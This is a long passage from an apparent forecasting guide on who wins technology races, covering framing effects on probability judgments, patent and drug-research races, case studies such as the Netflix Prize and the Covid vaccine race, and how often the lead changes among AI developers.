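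The claim about two outcomes has not always held. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for pairs of outcomes, and extended the theory to allow for this.

In a related pattern called partition dependence, people faced with N listed outcomes start near a probability of 1/N for each and adjust too little for what they know. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues looked for this in markets as well as in individual answers, using a laboratory experiment with 192 traders and three other sets of data (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, 2013).

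The experimenters divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges. They merged the two lowest ranges for one group of traders and the two highest for another. The Journalist's Resource, summarizing the study, gives the temperature in Münster as an example. A contract on 20 to 23.9 degrees traded at about 35 cents and one on 24 degrees or more at about 50 cents, or 85 cents together. A single contract on 20 degrees or more, which covers the same temperatures, traded at 71 cents.

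The average gap between split and merged contracts was 27 cents for financial questions, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. The gap would have been 33 cents if traders had ignored all evidence and given each of their three contracts an equal third. By that measure, prices were about 80% of the way to equal shares for finance and 45% for weather. The sessions were short and had no outside traders to correct the prices.

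Markets outside the laboratory showed the same tendency. In a contest lasting several weeks, 456 players traded on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. The probabilities they stated added up to more for split outcomes than for merged ones, by 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football. Prices in 153 markets on economic statistics leaned towards equal shares but were still adequate predictions. Across 6.3 million racehorse starts, according to Caltech's account of the study, bettors gave long shots better chances in races with fewer horses. This is consistent with a lean towards equal shares, which are larger in small races, but horses were not randomly assigned to races, and small races may differ in other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that other theories could explain any one of the four results but not all of them.

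### The same 40% with one rival and with six

The effects can shift a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose someone is certain to reach the threshold and the leader has a 40% chance of being first. In one race, a single rival has the other 60%, while in another, six rivals have 10% each.

For support theory, suppose that people see evidence in proportion to the true chances but give an unnamed group only 80% of the weight its members deserve. For partition dependence, suppose that the forecast gives 70% of its weight to the evidence and 30% to equal shares, which is less weight on equal shares than in the laboratory markets.

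| How the question presents the rivals | Leader's chance, support theory | Leader's chance, partition dependence | Strongest rival in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, named | 40% | 43% | 60% |
| Six rivals, as "someone else" | 45% | 43% | none |
| Six rivals, each named | 40% | 32% | 10% |

Both theories predict that naming the six rivals lowers the probability a forecaster states for the leader. But naming them also shows that the leader is four times as strong as any single rival, and the alternative-outcomes effect then makes the leader feel more likely to win than in the race against one strong rival. A forecaster could write down 32% for the leader and still feel confident that it will win.

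Forecasters can also judge each competitor separately against all the others. Under the same assumption about support, the leader gets 45% and each rival 12%. The rivals' estimates sum to 73%, which brings the total to 119%. In this example, dividing by the total lowers the leader's estimate to 38%, two points below its true chance, and leaves each rival's estimate less than half a point too high.

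The experiments measured the two effects on different scales, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Windschitl and Wells also suspected that their effect would be stronger when people don't know the probabilities, which is when unpacking can change judgments most.

Partition dependence can't explain why traders gave Anthropic only a 2.5% chance in January 2026. The list had ten options (eight named companies, "other" and "none"), so a pull towards equal shares would have raised Anthropic's price towards 10%. A single dominant rival could have made Anthropic seem weaker, but these experiments don't show that it did.

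### How well partition dependence replicates

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) ran preregistered replications of four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Rottenstreich, with 603 American adults. The studies change only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, yes or no, while asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven.

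The median answers were 24% for the first wording and 15% for the second. In a question about whether a candidate would get a job, they were 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten. Most effects were smaller than in the original paper, and a question about which of 30 large companies' shares would rise most showed no reliable difference.

Fox and Rottenstreich had also offered people a choice between a safe payment and a larger, riskier one. When the wording of the risky option suggested two outcomes, 23% chose it, against 11% when it suggested many. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. They judged the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies replicated, but the one that failed was the only one about decisions. The best evidence that the effect persists when people trade is still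 the market study by Sonnemann and colleagues.

A question about a race can be worded in two ways. "Will Anthropic be first to 1500?" suggests two outcomes, while "Which company will be first to 1500?" suggests one for each company. A forecaster can answer both, on different days if possible, and treat any gap between the answers as a sign of how much the wording affects the estimate.

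## Studies of patent and technology races

Researchers who study real races have to work out afterwards who was competing, who was ahead and what each firm knew about the others. Few industries keep good enough records for this, but the records of disk drive makers, drug companies and patent offices come close.

### Whether the firm behind innovates more

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied whether a disk drive maker's position relative to the leader helped explain its decision to innovate. Outsiders can usually tell which maker leads because drives have features that anyone can compare, such as capacity and physical size. Firms behind the leader innovated more, in line with Reinganum's theory of incumbents. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, shortages of finance and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker when firms made drives for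 their own computers and when there were many entrants.

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) presents a model in which followers often work harder than leaders. He cites Lerner's study as evidence of catching up, and also cites Khanna (1995), *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*.

A firm can innovate more than the leader and still be behind, because its improved drive may only match what the leader sold last year. The number of followers also matters more than how hard each one tries. If a leader and four followers all innovate equally often, the leader has a 20% chance of making the next innovation. If each follower innovates 25% more often than the leader, that chance falls only to 17%. In a similar example from Gilbert, an incumbent that spends twice as much on research as each of eight rivals makes the next innovation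 only 20% of the time.

Later disk-drive data suggest the opposite. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared makers above and below the median capacity in seven markets between 2005 and 2010. Makers above the median added more capacity in the next quarter in all seven. In desktop drives they added 124 gigabytes on average, against 99 for the others, but the gains varied so much from quarter to quarter that this gap could easily be chance. Wu also measured gains in gigabytes, which favours the leaders, because a 10% improvement adds twice as much to a 1,000-gigabyte drive as to a 500-gigabyte one.

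The two findings may also describe different stages of a technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms got their products to market by pioneering a new generation of drive or improving a young one, while the leaders of mature generations tended to keep their lead.

Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives, using data from 1981 to 1998. Established makers introduced the smaller drive later than newcomers, although it would have cost them less to do so and they had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. Igami estimated that at least 51% of the delay came from reluctance to take sales from their own older drives. That estimate depends on his model of how firms weigh future profits, but the delay itself appears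 in the data.

Before favouring a leader, then, a forecaster should ask whether someone could reach the threshold by improving the current kind of product, because the current lead is worth less if a new kind is needed. Public scores may give no warning of the change. Iansiti and Khanna (1995), in *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities*, found that customers saw mainframe computers improve steadily while the components changed abruptly, often making firms' existing skills obsolete.

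### Whether drug companies react to each other

Economics textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies racing to develop the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson tested whether drug companies behave this way, using confidential records from five American and five European firms that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years and showed spending on each narrow research programme, such as the one for ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs.

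Cockburn explains the test in a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999) by comparing a race to a gold rush. When someone finds gold, prospectors all arrive at once, and each nugget one of them finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research is a race, firms should raise their spending together, and one firm's success should make its rivals less productive.

Firms might also increase spending at the same time because they are all responding to the same scientific discovery. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated the publication of each paper as an event that could trigger such spending.

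Neither prediction held. A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. Cockburn reports no correlation with competitors' spending, but the abstract of the original paper, Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?*, describes the correlation as weak. A company whose competitors produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average itself produced about 2% more, probably because firms learn from each other's results.

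This supports estimating each competitor's hazard rate from its own past spending, without raising it because a rival has sped up. The spillover has little effect on who wins. If the three followers in the earlier four-rival race all become 50% more productive, and the 10-to-2 relationship still holds for such a large change, the leader becomes 10% more productive. Its share of the wins is then 34%, compared with 32% without the spillover.

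Drug discovery may be an unusually calm race because it has many prizes. At least a dozen ACE inhibitors reached the market after Squibb patented the first one in 1977, whereas only one competitor can be first to reach a single public threshold. The study also covered only discovery, so it doesn't show whether firms race harder in clinical trials. Another possible explanation, which Cockburn raises, is that firms may already have given up wherever a rival had a big head start. Firms that drop out don't react to rivals either, so the records could look much the same in either case.

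### How close second place was

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) introduced a way to look for such near-ties across the whole US patent system.

The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a company can file for an invention without knowing that a rival has already done so. The examiner of the later application rejects any claim that the earlier one fully describes, citing the earlier one by number. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million letters from examiners by computer to find these rejections. They counted the two applications as a race if the filing dates were less than 18 months apart. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers filed for a way of detecting heart signals, and Pacesetter filed for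 an overlapping one eight months later. Both got patents, but Pacesetter lost the claims that overlapped.

Between 10% and 11% of patents were in races. The share of inventions with a close second is about half that, because each race involves two patents for one invention. If 10 of every 100 patents are in races, there are five races and 90 uncontested patents, or 95 inventions. Five of those 95 (5.3%) had a rival less than 18 months behind. The table applies the same arithmetic to the fields that Thompson and Kuhn compared, using patents from 2005.

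| Field | Patents in races | Inventions with a close second |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 15.7% | about 8.5% |
| Communications | 13.0% | about 7% |
| Semiconductors | 10.1% | about 5% |
| Biotechnology | 4.9% | about 2.5% |

The fields may differ partly because biotechnology patents are easier to enforce, which gives a firm that expects to lose more reason to stay out. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Thompson's summary of the work, suggests that biotechnology firms may also avoid races by buying their rivals or leaving the field.

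These figures understate how often inventions have a close second, because they leave out rivals that gave up before filing and rivals whose applications overlapped too little for an examiner to reject a claim. People write race questions about thresholds that several competitors are visibly chasing, so second place should be close much more often in those races than in the table.

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have left an even clearer record. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which can keep a structure private until its authors publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the deposit dates to find cases where two teams had finished the same structure independently and the second had deposited its work before the first's became public. An outsider who saw one team announce a result could not have known that another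 had already finished.

Second place was worth a lot in both settings. Hill and Stein found that the beaten team's paper received about 45% of the pair's citations. In Thompson and Kuhn's data, two thirds of the losers got a patent, though it was narrower and took 0.7 years longer on average. When second place is worth this much, a competitor that is behind will often keep going.

Competitors also keep going because they don't know they have lost. A patent race can be over for 18 months before the loser finds out, and the winner usually waits about three years to learn which claims it has won. An outside forecaster could easily think a race is still open after it has ended.

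### What losing does to the next race

Thresholds often come in series, such as 1500 and then 1550 on the same leaderboard, so it matters what the loser of one race does next. Thompson and Kuhn compared winners and losers that had filed patent applications within six months of each other, when the order could depend on something as small as a lawyer's illness. Winners did 14% more follow-on research on the same invention, as measured by later patents citing their own, and stayed closer to the original idea. Losers tended to move to a related idea. Winners and losers did not differ in total research spending, since a large company wins and loses many races at once.

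Hong (2024) argues in *Beyond the finish line* that losing a race leads a firm to innovate more overall than winning does, because managers worry about their own positions. Winners could still do more follow-on research if losers work harder on other projects. The result on follow-on research is more relevant to a race for the next threshold on the same measure, and it implies a small advantage for the previous winner.

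### How often the early leader finished first

None of these studies counts how often the early leader won. Thompson and Kuhn's data come closest, but they are easy to misread. The 100 companies with the most patents won about half of their close races, and their win rates varied about as much as they would if coin tosses had decided the races, with slightly fewer very high or very low rates.

Strength may still affect who wins. If the biggest companies mostly race each other, their average win rate has to be near 50%, because every win for one is a loss for another. The test also used only races in which both sides filed within six months of each other. Suppose a strong firm files eight months before a weaker one on average, with a standard deviation of 10 months. The strong firm wins 79% of all races between them, but only 61% of those with filings less than six months apart. When one competitor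 is far better, its rival often never files, so the race doesn't appear in the data.

Other evidence suggests that a firm's strength does affect its chance of winning. Schroth and Szalay's *Cash breeds Success* (2010) used American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, and found that a firm was more likely to win a race if it held more cash and less likely if its rivals did. Cash holdings appear in company accounts, so they are one of the few useful measures of strength that outsiders can get without relying on public scores. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn reported that firms in races had filed 53% more patents in the previous five years than patenting firms in general, and spent 9% more on research per employee. Companies in a close race are therefore already a selected group, and a forecaster should expect them to differ less from one another than companies across the whole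 industry do.

Being first in the records can also differ from being first to invent. Until March 2013, American law gave a disputed patent to whoever had invented first. In practice the first to file nearly always kept it, because a formal dispute typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees. In the 2007 fiscal year, the later filer won the patent in only seven disputes. A forecaster in those years would have done better to predict who would file first than who would invent first.

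### Winners that outsiders had not listed

Gilbert's survey describes many inventions by people from unrelated occupations. A vet invented the pneumatic tyre, an undertaker the automatic telephone exchange, and a patent lawyer the photocopying process that Xerox later sold. New competitors also come from neighbouring industries. When chipmaking began to depend on precise lenses, the camera companies Canon and Nikon threatened the established equipment makers. One study that Gilbert cites found that most innovations in food processing came from other industries, foreign firms and individuals.

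A forecaster can't use these stories to estimate how often an unexpected company wins, because people retell the surprising cases and rarely the many in which the obvious company won. The food-processing study is better evidence, but it covers only one industry, and specialists may already have known about an innovator that came from another industry.

Thompson and Kuhn report that about 21% of the winners in their close races were "small entities", the patent office's category for independent inventors, small businesses and non-profit organisations such as universities. The figure for losers was 18.5%, so small competitors that got as far as filing did at least as well as larger ones. Some of them were surely well known in their fields, so 21% is better read as a rough ceiling on the share of unlisted winners in races like these. The expert panel on the Kalshi coding market gave unlisted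 companies only 9.5%. A lower figure makes sense there because the market depended on a public table of scores, and a newcomer would probably have needed a great deal of money to top it.

### Failed firms and remembered leaders

Firms that fail leave fewer records, which affects all three quantities. Clayton Christensen's history of the *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) describes how most of the integrated companies that founded the industry were driven out. Wu counted ten makers at the start of the 2000s and three in 2011. Anyone who studied only the three survivors would see companies that had stayed near the front for years and conclude that leads last.

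Suppose the early leader won 40 of 100 past races. In 30 of the 60 it lost, the leader later went out of business and its records disappeared, so a historian can find only 70 races. The early leader won 57% of those, and a forecaster who used that figure would overestimate the next leader's chance of winning by 17 percentage points.

The studies differ in how well they account for competitors that failed or dropped out. Igami typed up 23 annual volumes of an industry publication that listed each year's disk-drive makers, including those that later disappeared. Cockburn and Henderson's ten companies had all survived long enough to provide two decades of files. Thompson and Kuhn's data omit applications abandoned before publication, because these stay secret. Their comparison of public companies also leaves out every race in which the loser abandoned its application, because the patent office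 gives too little information to identify the firm.

People also tend to remember the eventual winner as having been ahead all along. For example, most people know Bell as the inventor of the telephone but don't know that Gray filed on the same day. Forecasters estimating how often early leaders win should therefore use rankings recorded at the time, such as trade yearbooks, archived leaderboards or the list of outcomes in an old market.

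For each past race in the same field, the forecaster picks a date as far before the finish as today is from the likely finish of the current race. They record who led on that date, whether the leader won, how far behind the runner-up finished, and whether the winner was on the list. Twenty races are enough for a rough answer. If the leader won eight of them, the current leader's estimated chance of winning is 40%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. If none of ten past races had an unlisted winner, a better starting estimate than zero for the chance of one next time is 1 in 12, or about 8%, by Laplace's rule.

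## Four races examined one by one

Statistics on many races rarely record what outsiders could see while a race was still open. The four races here are documented well enough to compare what people knew at particular dates with what happened next. They are famous partly because they ended strangely, so they can't be used to estimate how often leaders win or how often nobody does.

### The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

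On 2 October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. It measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake in stars. Netflix's own program scored 0.9525, and the threshold was 10% lower, at 0.8572.

Under the rules published by Netflix (2006), the first team to reach the threshold would not necessarily win. Netflix scored each entry on two halves of a secret set of ratings, showing one score on a public leaderboard and keeping the other hidden. Once a team's public score reached the threshold, everyone had another 30 days to enter, and the entry with the best hidden score at the end would win. In a tie, the earlier entry would win.

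| Date | Public leader | Improvement on Netflix's program |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | BellKor | 8.46% |
| October 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 9.44% |
| March 2009 | Pragmatic Theory | 9.64% |
| 26 June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 10.05% |
| 26 July 2009, at the close | The Ensemble | 10.10% |

BellKor was a team of three researchers at AT&T. Every later leader in the table except Pragmatic Theory was a merger of earlier teams.

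The forecasts on record are about when a team would reach 10%. In a 2006 poll on KDnuggets, a news site for data analysts, a third of respondents said it would never happen, and the median answer of the rest was mid-2007 (KDnuggets' *Netflix Grand Prize* (2007)). A year later, a third still said never, and the median of the rest had moved to between July and September 2008. The editors thought this "very reasonable", since the best team needed only another 1.5 points (KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2007)).

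BellKor had gained 8.46 points in thirteen months. At that pace, the rest of the way to 10% would have taken about ten weeks, but it took nearly 20 months. Yehuda Koren, a member of BellKor, judged the difficulty better, saying in a CNN report reposted by Slice of SciFi (2007) that the first 5% was much easier than the last 5% and that he wasn't sure anyone could reach 10%. Neither poll covered which team would win, and there seem to be no recorded odds on that.

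Netflix also gave a $50,000 prize each year for the most progress, and the 2007 race for it resembled the final one. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) describes how BellKor led comfortably for most of the summer. The day before the close, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. BellKor responded with its best entry, which it had been saving, but its two remaining serious rivals then merged and tied with it. The merged team would have won the tie because its entry had arrived 72 seconds earlier. BellKor then used its last entry and finished with 8.43% against 8.38%.

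In spring 2009, two teams were tied with an error of 0.8596 on the public half of the ratings, where the 10% threshold was 0.8563. One was Pragmatic Theory, two people from Quebec with full-time jobs, and the other was BellKor in BigChaos. On 26 June they appeared on the leaderboard as a single team with 0.8558, which started the final 30 days.

*Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) describes the rest of the race from the perspective of Sill's group, the Grand Prize Team, which was 0.0036 behind. The team had improved by about 0.0019 since February, so at that pace it needed more than eight months to close the gap, and only one month remained. It merged with another alliance to form The Ensemble, a group of 30 people, which by 23 July had privately reached 0.8554, better than the public leader's score.

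The Ensemble kept this score off the leaderboard for two days because it feared rivals would work harder or recruit more people. With less than 24 hours to go, it published the score and took first place. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched the score shortly before the close, and The Ensemble then submitted 0.8553 in the last minutes.

The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard but lost the prize. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives the hidden scores as 0.856704 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and 0.856714 for The Ensemble. Netflix rounded both to 0.8567 and awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because its entry had arrived 20 minutes earlier. Until Netflix announced the result on 21 September, anyone who read only the leaderboard would have thought The Ensemble had won.

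Mergers helped so much because of the way averaging works. Suppose two systems have the same mean squared error v, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of

v(1 + ρ) / 2

If both systems score 0.8596 and the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.98, averaging their predictions gives a score of 0.8558. Two teams that made almost the same mistakes could therefore have crossed the threshold just by combining their answers. The winners also made real advances in the last months, so averaging may not explain the whole gain. But a forecaster who judged each team by its own slow progress would have missed how much two teams could gain by combining.

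### The DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 and 2005

DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile desert course fastest on 13 March 2004. Sandstorm, the entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, was the obvious leader and started in first position. Scientific American reported at the start that Sandstorm was one of the three best of 21 robots in the qualifying test, along with a desert buggy from the defence contractor Elbit and a car built by Caltech students.

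Sandstorm went further than any other vehicle, but it got only 7.4 miles before it ran off the edge of a bend, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*. Eight of the 15 entries failed to complete one mile, and the race was over in about four hours (The Washington Times, 2004).

No numerical odds from before the race seem to survive. Battle Updates, a small military news site, later reported that few people had expected any robot to finish, but many had expected the Red Team and others to come close. If that is accurate, observers were right that the Red Team would lead and that no robot would finish, but they greatly overestimated how far the robots would get. The qualifying test used a short obstacle course, so it could rank the robots without showing whether any of them could drive 142 miles.

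A hazard rate per mile gives an idea of how far away the threshold was. If Sandstorm broke down on average once every 7.4 miles, and was equally likely to do so on every mile, its chance of finishing would have been about one in 200 million. To have an even chance of completing the next course, which was 132 miles long, a vehicle would need to average about 190 miles between breakdowns, or 26 times Sandstorm's distance. Sandstorm's rate is very rough because it is based on one breakdown.

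DARPA later told Congress that it started planning another race the following month. It also doubled the prize. On 8 October 2005, less than 19 months after the failure, five vehicles finished the new course. Stanford University, which had not been among the leaders in 2004, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Vision Systems Design gives Stanford's lead over the next vehicle as 11 minutes and 42 seconds, under 3% of the winning time.

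There seem to be no recorded odds on the 2005 race either. The 2004 results would have been a poor basis for them, because no entry had covered more than about 5% of the course. The results showed which teams avoided early mistakes, but not which could keep going for the seven hours needed to win. Anyone who concluded from the 2004 results that the task was out of reach for many years would also have been wrong.

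### Covid-19 vaccines, 2020

Dozens of groups were trying to develop a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, and which was first depends on the threshold. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, before a large trial had tested it. American forecasts usually set the threshold at emergency authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration, which the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was the first to receive, on 11 December.

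In the spring, the press had a different favourite. On 28 April, KFF Health News' *A Front-Runner Jumps Out Ahead In Race For A Vaccine* (2020) summarised a New York Times report that put the University of Oxford ahead of Moderna, an American biotechnology company. Earlier Oxford trials had shown that a similar vaccine was safe, so the university's scientists could skip some early steps, and they hoped to have a few million doses by September. Two days later, the drug company AstraZeneca agreed to manufacture the vaccine and aimed to make 100 million doses by the end of the year (Fourcade and Lauerman, *In race to make a coronavirus vaccine, AstraZeneca joins forces with Oxford*, 2020).

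Moderna drew the most attention in May, when it announced encouraging results from eight volunteers. Its share price soared, although it published no data. Zimmer, Sheikh and Weiland (2020), who reported this for the New York Times, mentioned Pfizer only as one of several companies that had begun early tests. In mid-July, Fortune (2020) wrote mainly about Oxford's vaccine, which AstraZeneca said it could start delivering by the end of September if it worked. At the time, at least 22 other candidates were in clinical trials.

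Moderna and Pfizer started their large trials on 27 July. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September after a volunteer fell ill, and its American trial didn't restart until late October. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and Moderna followed a week later. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and AstraZeneca's on 30 December. The US authorised Pfizer's on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December.

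The spring favourites were the developers that had started testing people earliest, but the finish depended on trials in which volunteers randomly received either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither they nor the company knew which. An independent board compared the two groups only after a set number of infections. Until then, even the company didn't know whether its vaccine worked, which was the most important fact about its progress.

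Suppose a trial has 40,000 volunteers, half of them on the placebo, and 0.5% of unprotected people catch the disease each month. If the vaccine prevents 90% of cases, there would be 100 infections a month in the placebo group and 10 in the vaccinated group, so the trial would reach 94 infections, the number in Pfizer's first announcement, in 26 days. If only 0.1% caught the disease each month, this would take more than four months. At the 0.5% rate, a vaccine that prevented only half of cases would take just 19 days, because more of the vaccinated volunteers would fall ill. A slow count can therefore be due to either rare infections or a good vaccine.

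The autumn wave of infections sped up both American trials without favouring either company. Trial design probably affected the order in which they finished. Pfizer gave its second dose after three weeks and Moderna after four, and Pfizer started counting infections one week after the second dose, while Moderna waited two. Pfizer therefore started counting each volunteer's infections two weeks sooner after the first dose. The companies published these details in September, so a forecaster could have used them.

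The forecasts on record were wrong in different directions:

- In May, the professional forecasters of Good Judgment gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021 (Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020)). By the end of March 2021, more than 90 million Americans had received at least one dose, so 9% looks much too low unless "widely available" had a very strict meaning.
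- In a survey published in September, 28 vaccine experts gave a median 40% chance that the first field study would not show that its vaccine worked (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020)). It did work, which is no great surprise at 60%.
- Also in September, a panel described by McAndrew (2020) thought October the most likely month for emergency authorisation in the US, and expected the first such vaccine to be about 50% effective. It came in December, with a vaccine that was about 95% effective.
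- On 19 November, after both companies had announced results, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 16 December and a 50% chance that authorisation would come between 12 and 21 December. It came on 11 December (Metaculus' *When will an efficacious COVID-19 vaccine obtain emergency use authorization* (2020)).

In early October, the FDA asked companies for about two months of safety data following the second dose, which made the panel's October date impossible. A regulator can change the threshold during a race, and this change delayed every competitor.

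None of these forecasts gave odds for each developer. *COVID 19 Vaccine Predictions*, a model of when the first approval would come, used experts' estimates of the chance of success for seven types of vaccine. Grouping competitors that share a technology is sensible. Pfizer and Moderna both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before, so if it had failed for one it would probably have failed for the other.

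Other forecasts exist only in people's memories. A writer in UnHerd recalled telling friends in May 2020 that emergency authorisation by the end of the year was the most likely outcome. That would have been an excellent forecast, but nobody can check that the writer made it, and people are more likely to recall predictions that came true.

### The Google Lunar X Prize, 2007 to 2018

In September 2007, the X Prize Foundation and Google offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back images. The full prize fund of $30 million included money for reaching specific milestones. The task was hard even for governments. No one had made a soft landing on the Moon since the 1970s, and no one did so again until China's Chang'e 3 in 2013 (WGBH (2018)).

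This race had no common measure of progress. Teams could report contracts, tests and money raised, but it was hard to rank a team with a finished lander and no rocket against one with a rocket and a half-built lander. The closest thing to a list of leaders was the group of five finalists still in the contest in January 2018.

There seem to be no recorded odds. On 23 January 2018 the foundation announced that no finalist would attempt a launch by the 31 March deadline, citing fundraising, technical problems and regulation (XPRIZE published the full text). In the same statement it wrote that it "did expect a winner by now". That is the closest thing to a forecast, but the foundation wrote it in hindsight and had every reason to hope for a winner.

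That deadline had already been extended, twice according to WGBH and several times according to SpaceNews, which also says the foundation had already ruled out another extension. Anyone who forecast that no team would win by an earlier deadline would have been right, but a team could still have won the prize in the extra time.

One finalist, Moon Express, was relying on a new rocket from Rocket Lab. The rocket succeeded shortly before the prize ended, but GeekWire pointed out that the lander still had to make a complex series of manoeuvres to get from Earth orbit to the Moon. Another finalist, the Israeli team SpaceIL, continued without the prize and reached the Moon in April 2019, but its lander crashed there, so another year's extension would not have been enough for the team.

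### Visibility, mergers and deadlines

| Race | What outsiders could see | Mergers and late entry | Near the deadline | "None" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | A frequently updated score, but not the one that decided the prize | Two leaders merged to cross the line, and 30 rivals then joined forces | The public lead changed hands on the last day | Avoided, with over two years to spare |
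| DARPA | A short qualifying test, team videos and then the race itself | Stanford overtook the 2004 leaders | Everyone raced on the same day | Happened in 2004 but not in 2005 |
| Vaccines | Trial dates and designs, but no results before November | Oxford and BioNTech each had a large company as a partner | No fixed closing date | Possible only for questions with a closing date |
| Moon | Teams' own announcements | None that changed the result | Organisers moved the date, then ended the race early | Happened |

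Progress in the Netflix Prize was easier to see than in the other races, but the winner was not much easier to forecast. The leaderboard showed very well which teams were strongest, but not which were talking to each other or holding back an entry. A strong team that stops posting new scores shortly before such a contest closes may well be hiding something. The same silence from a Moon team would more likely mean trouble, since a team that needs investors wants to publicise good news.

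It made sense for The Ensemble to submit late, because an entry in the last few minutes gives rivals no time to respond, while an early one shows them how much they need to improve. But the earlier entry usually wins a tie. Ties are rare in most contests, but here one nearly decided the 2007 finish and did decide the 2009 finish. Leaders should therefore submit a good entry early enough to win ties and keep a better one in reserve.

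The decay formula assumes a constant daily chance, which is badly wrong for a contest like this one. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos led publicly for 29 of the last 30 days, but a forecaster should not have become much more confident in it as those days passed without a new leader. For a Moon launch, which takes months to prepare, the formula instead overstates the chance of a late win. The foundation knew 67 days before the deadline that nobody would make it. Whether the last days matter most depends on how long the final step takes, which outsiders can usually find out.

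Mergers also tend to come near the end, because by then teams know that they can't win alone. In the earlier race between four rivals, the leader has a 42% chance of winning if there is no deadline. If the three followers merge and simply add their rates, the leader's chance stays the same, but the merged team becomes the favourite at 58%. A question that lists the followers separately needs a rule for who gets credit if the merged team wins. Without one, even a correct forecast of the race may not be rewarded.

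"None" was a temporary result in the DARPA race, because the organisers wanted a winner and could run it again. Suppose a prize has a 10% chance of being won each year. The chance of a winner is 41% with a five-year deadline, and 65% if the organisers are certain to add another five years when nobody wins. The right forecast is 41% if the question closes at the first deadline, and 65% if it is about whether anyone will ever win the prize.

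## How often the lead among AI developers changes, and what stays hidden

AI developers release new models every few weeks and outside organisations score them, so the public record of who was ahead on a given day is much fuller than it was for driverless cars or vaccines. But it covers only released models, and some of the most important results of 2025 and 2026 came from systems outsiders had never seen.

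### Models lose the lead faster than companies do

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models led it, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

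The Decoder's news summary *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which is easy to misread because OpenAI often replaced its own model. Epoch AI's later list of record-holders, based on data from 1 September 2026, also contains 17 changes since GPT-4, but only nine of them moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, in four spells of roughly two to seven months. Anthropic and Google led in between, for 16 to 84 days at a time.

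Epoch's dates also show how long a lead tends to last from any given day, which a forecaster needs to know when predicting who will lead on a later date. The table is calculated by looking ahead from every possible starting day, beginning with 29 February 2024.

| Time ahead | Same model still leads | Same company leads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48% | 78% |
| 90 days | 2% | 60% |
| 180 days | 0% | 63% |

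The company figure stops falling after 90 days because OpenAI kept regaining the lead. When OpenAI led, it also led three months later 71% of the time. When Anthropic or Google led, the same company led three months later 11% of the time. Always naming OpenAI would have correctly predicted the leader three months ahead 75% of the time, more often than naming the current leader. But that rule is obvious only in hindsight, and it rests on nine spells in the lead. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 and still held it on 1 September, so the rule would have failed that June.

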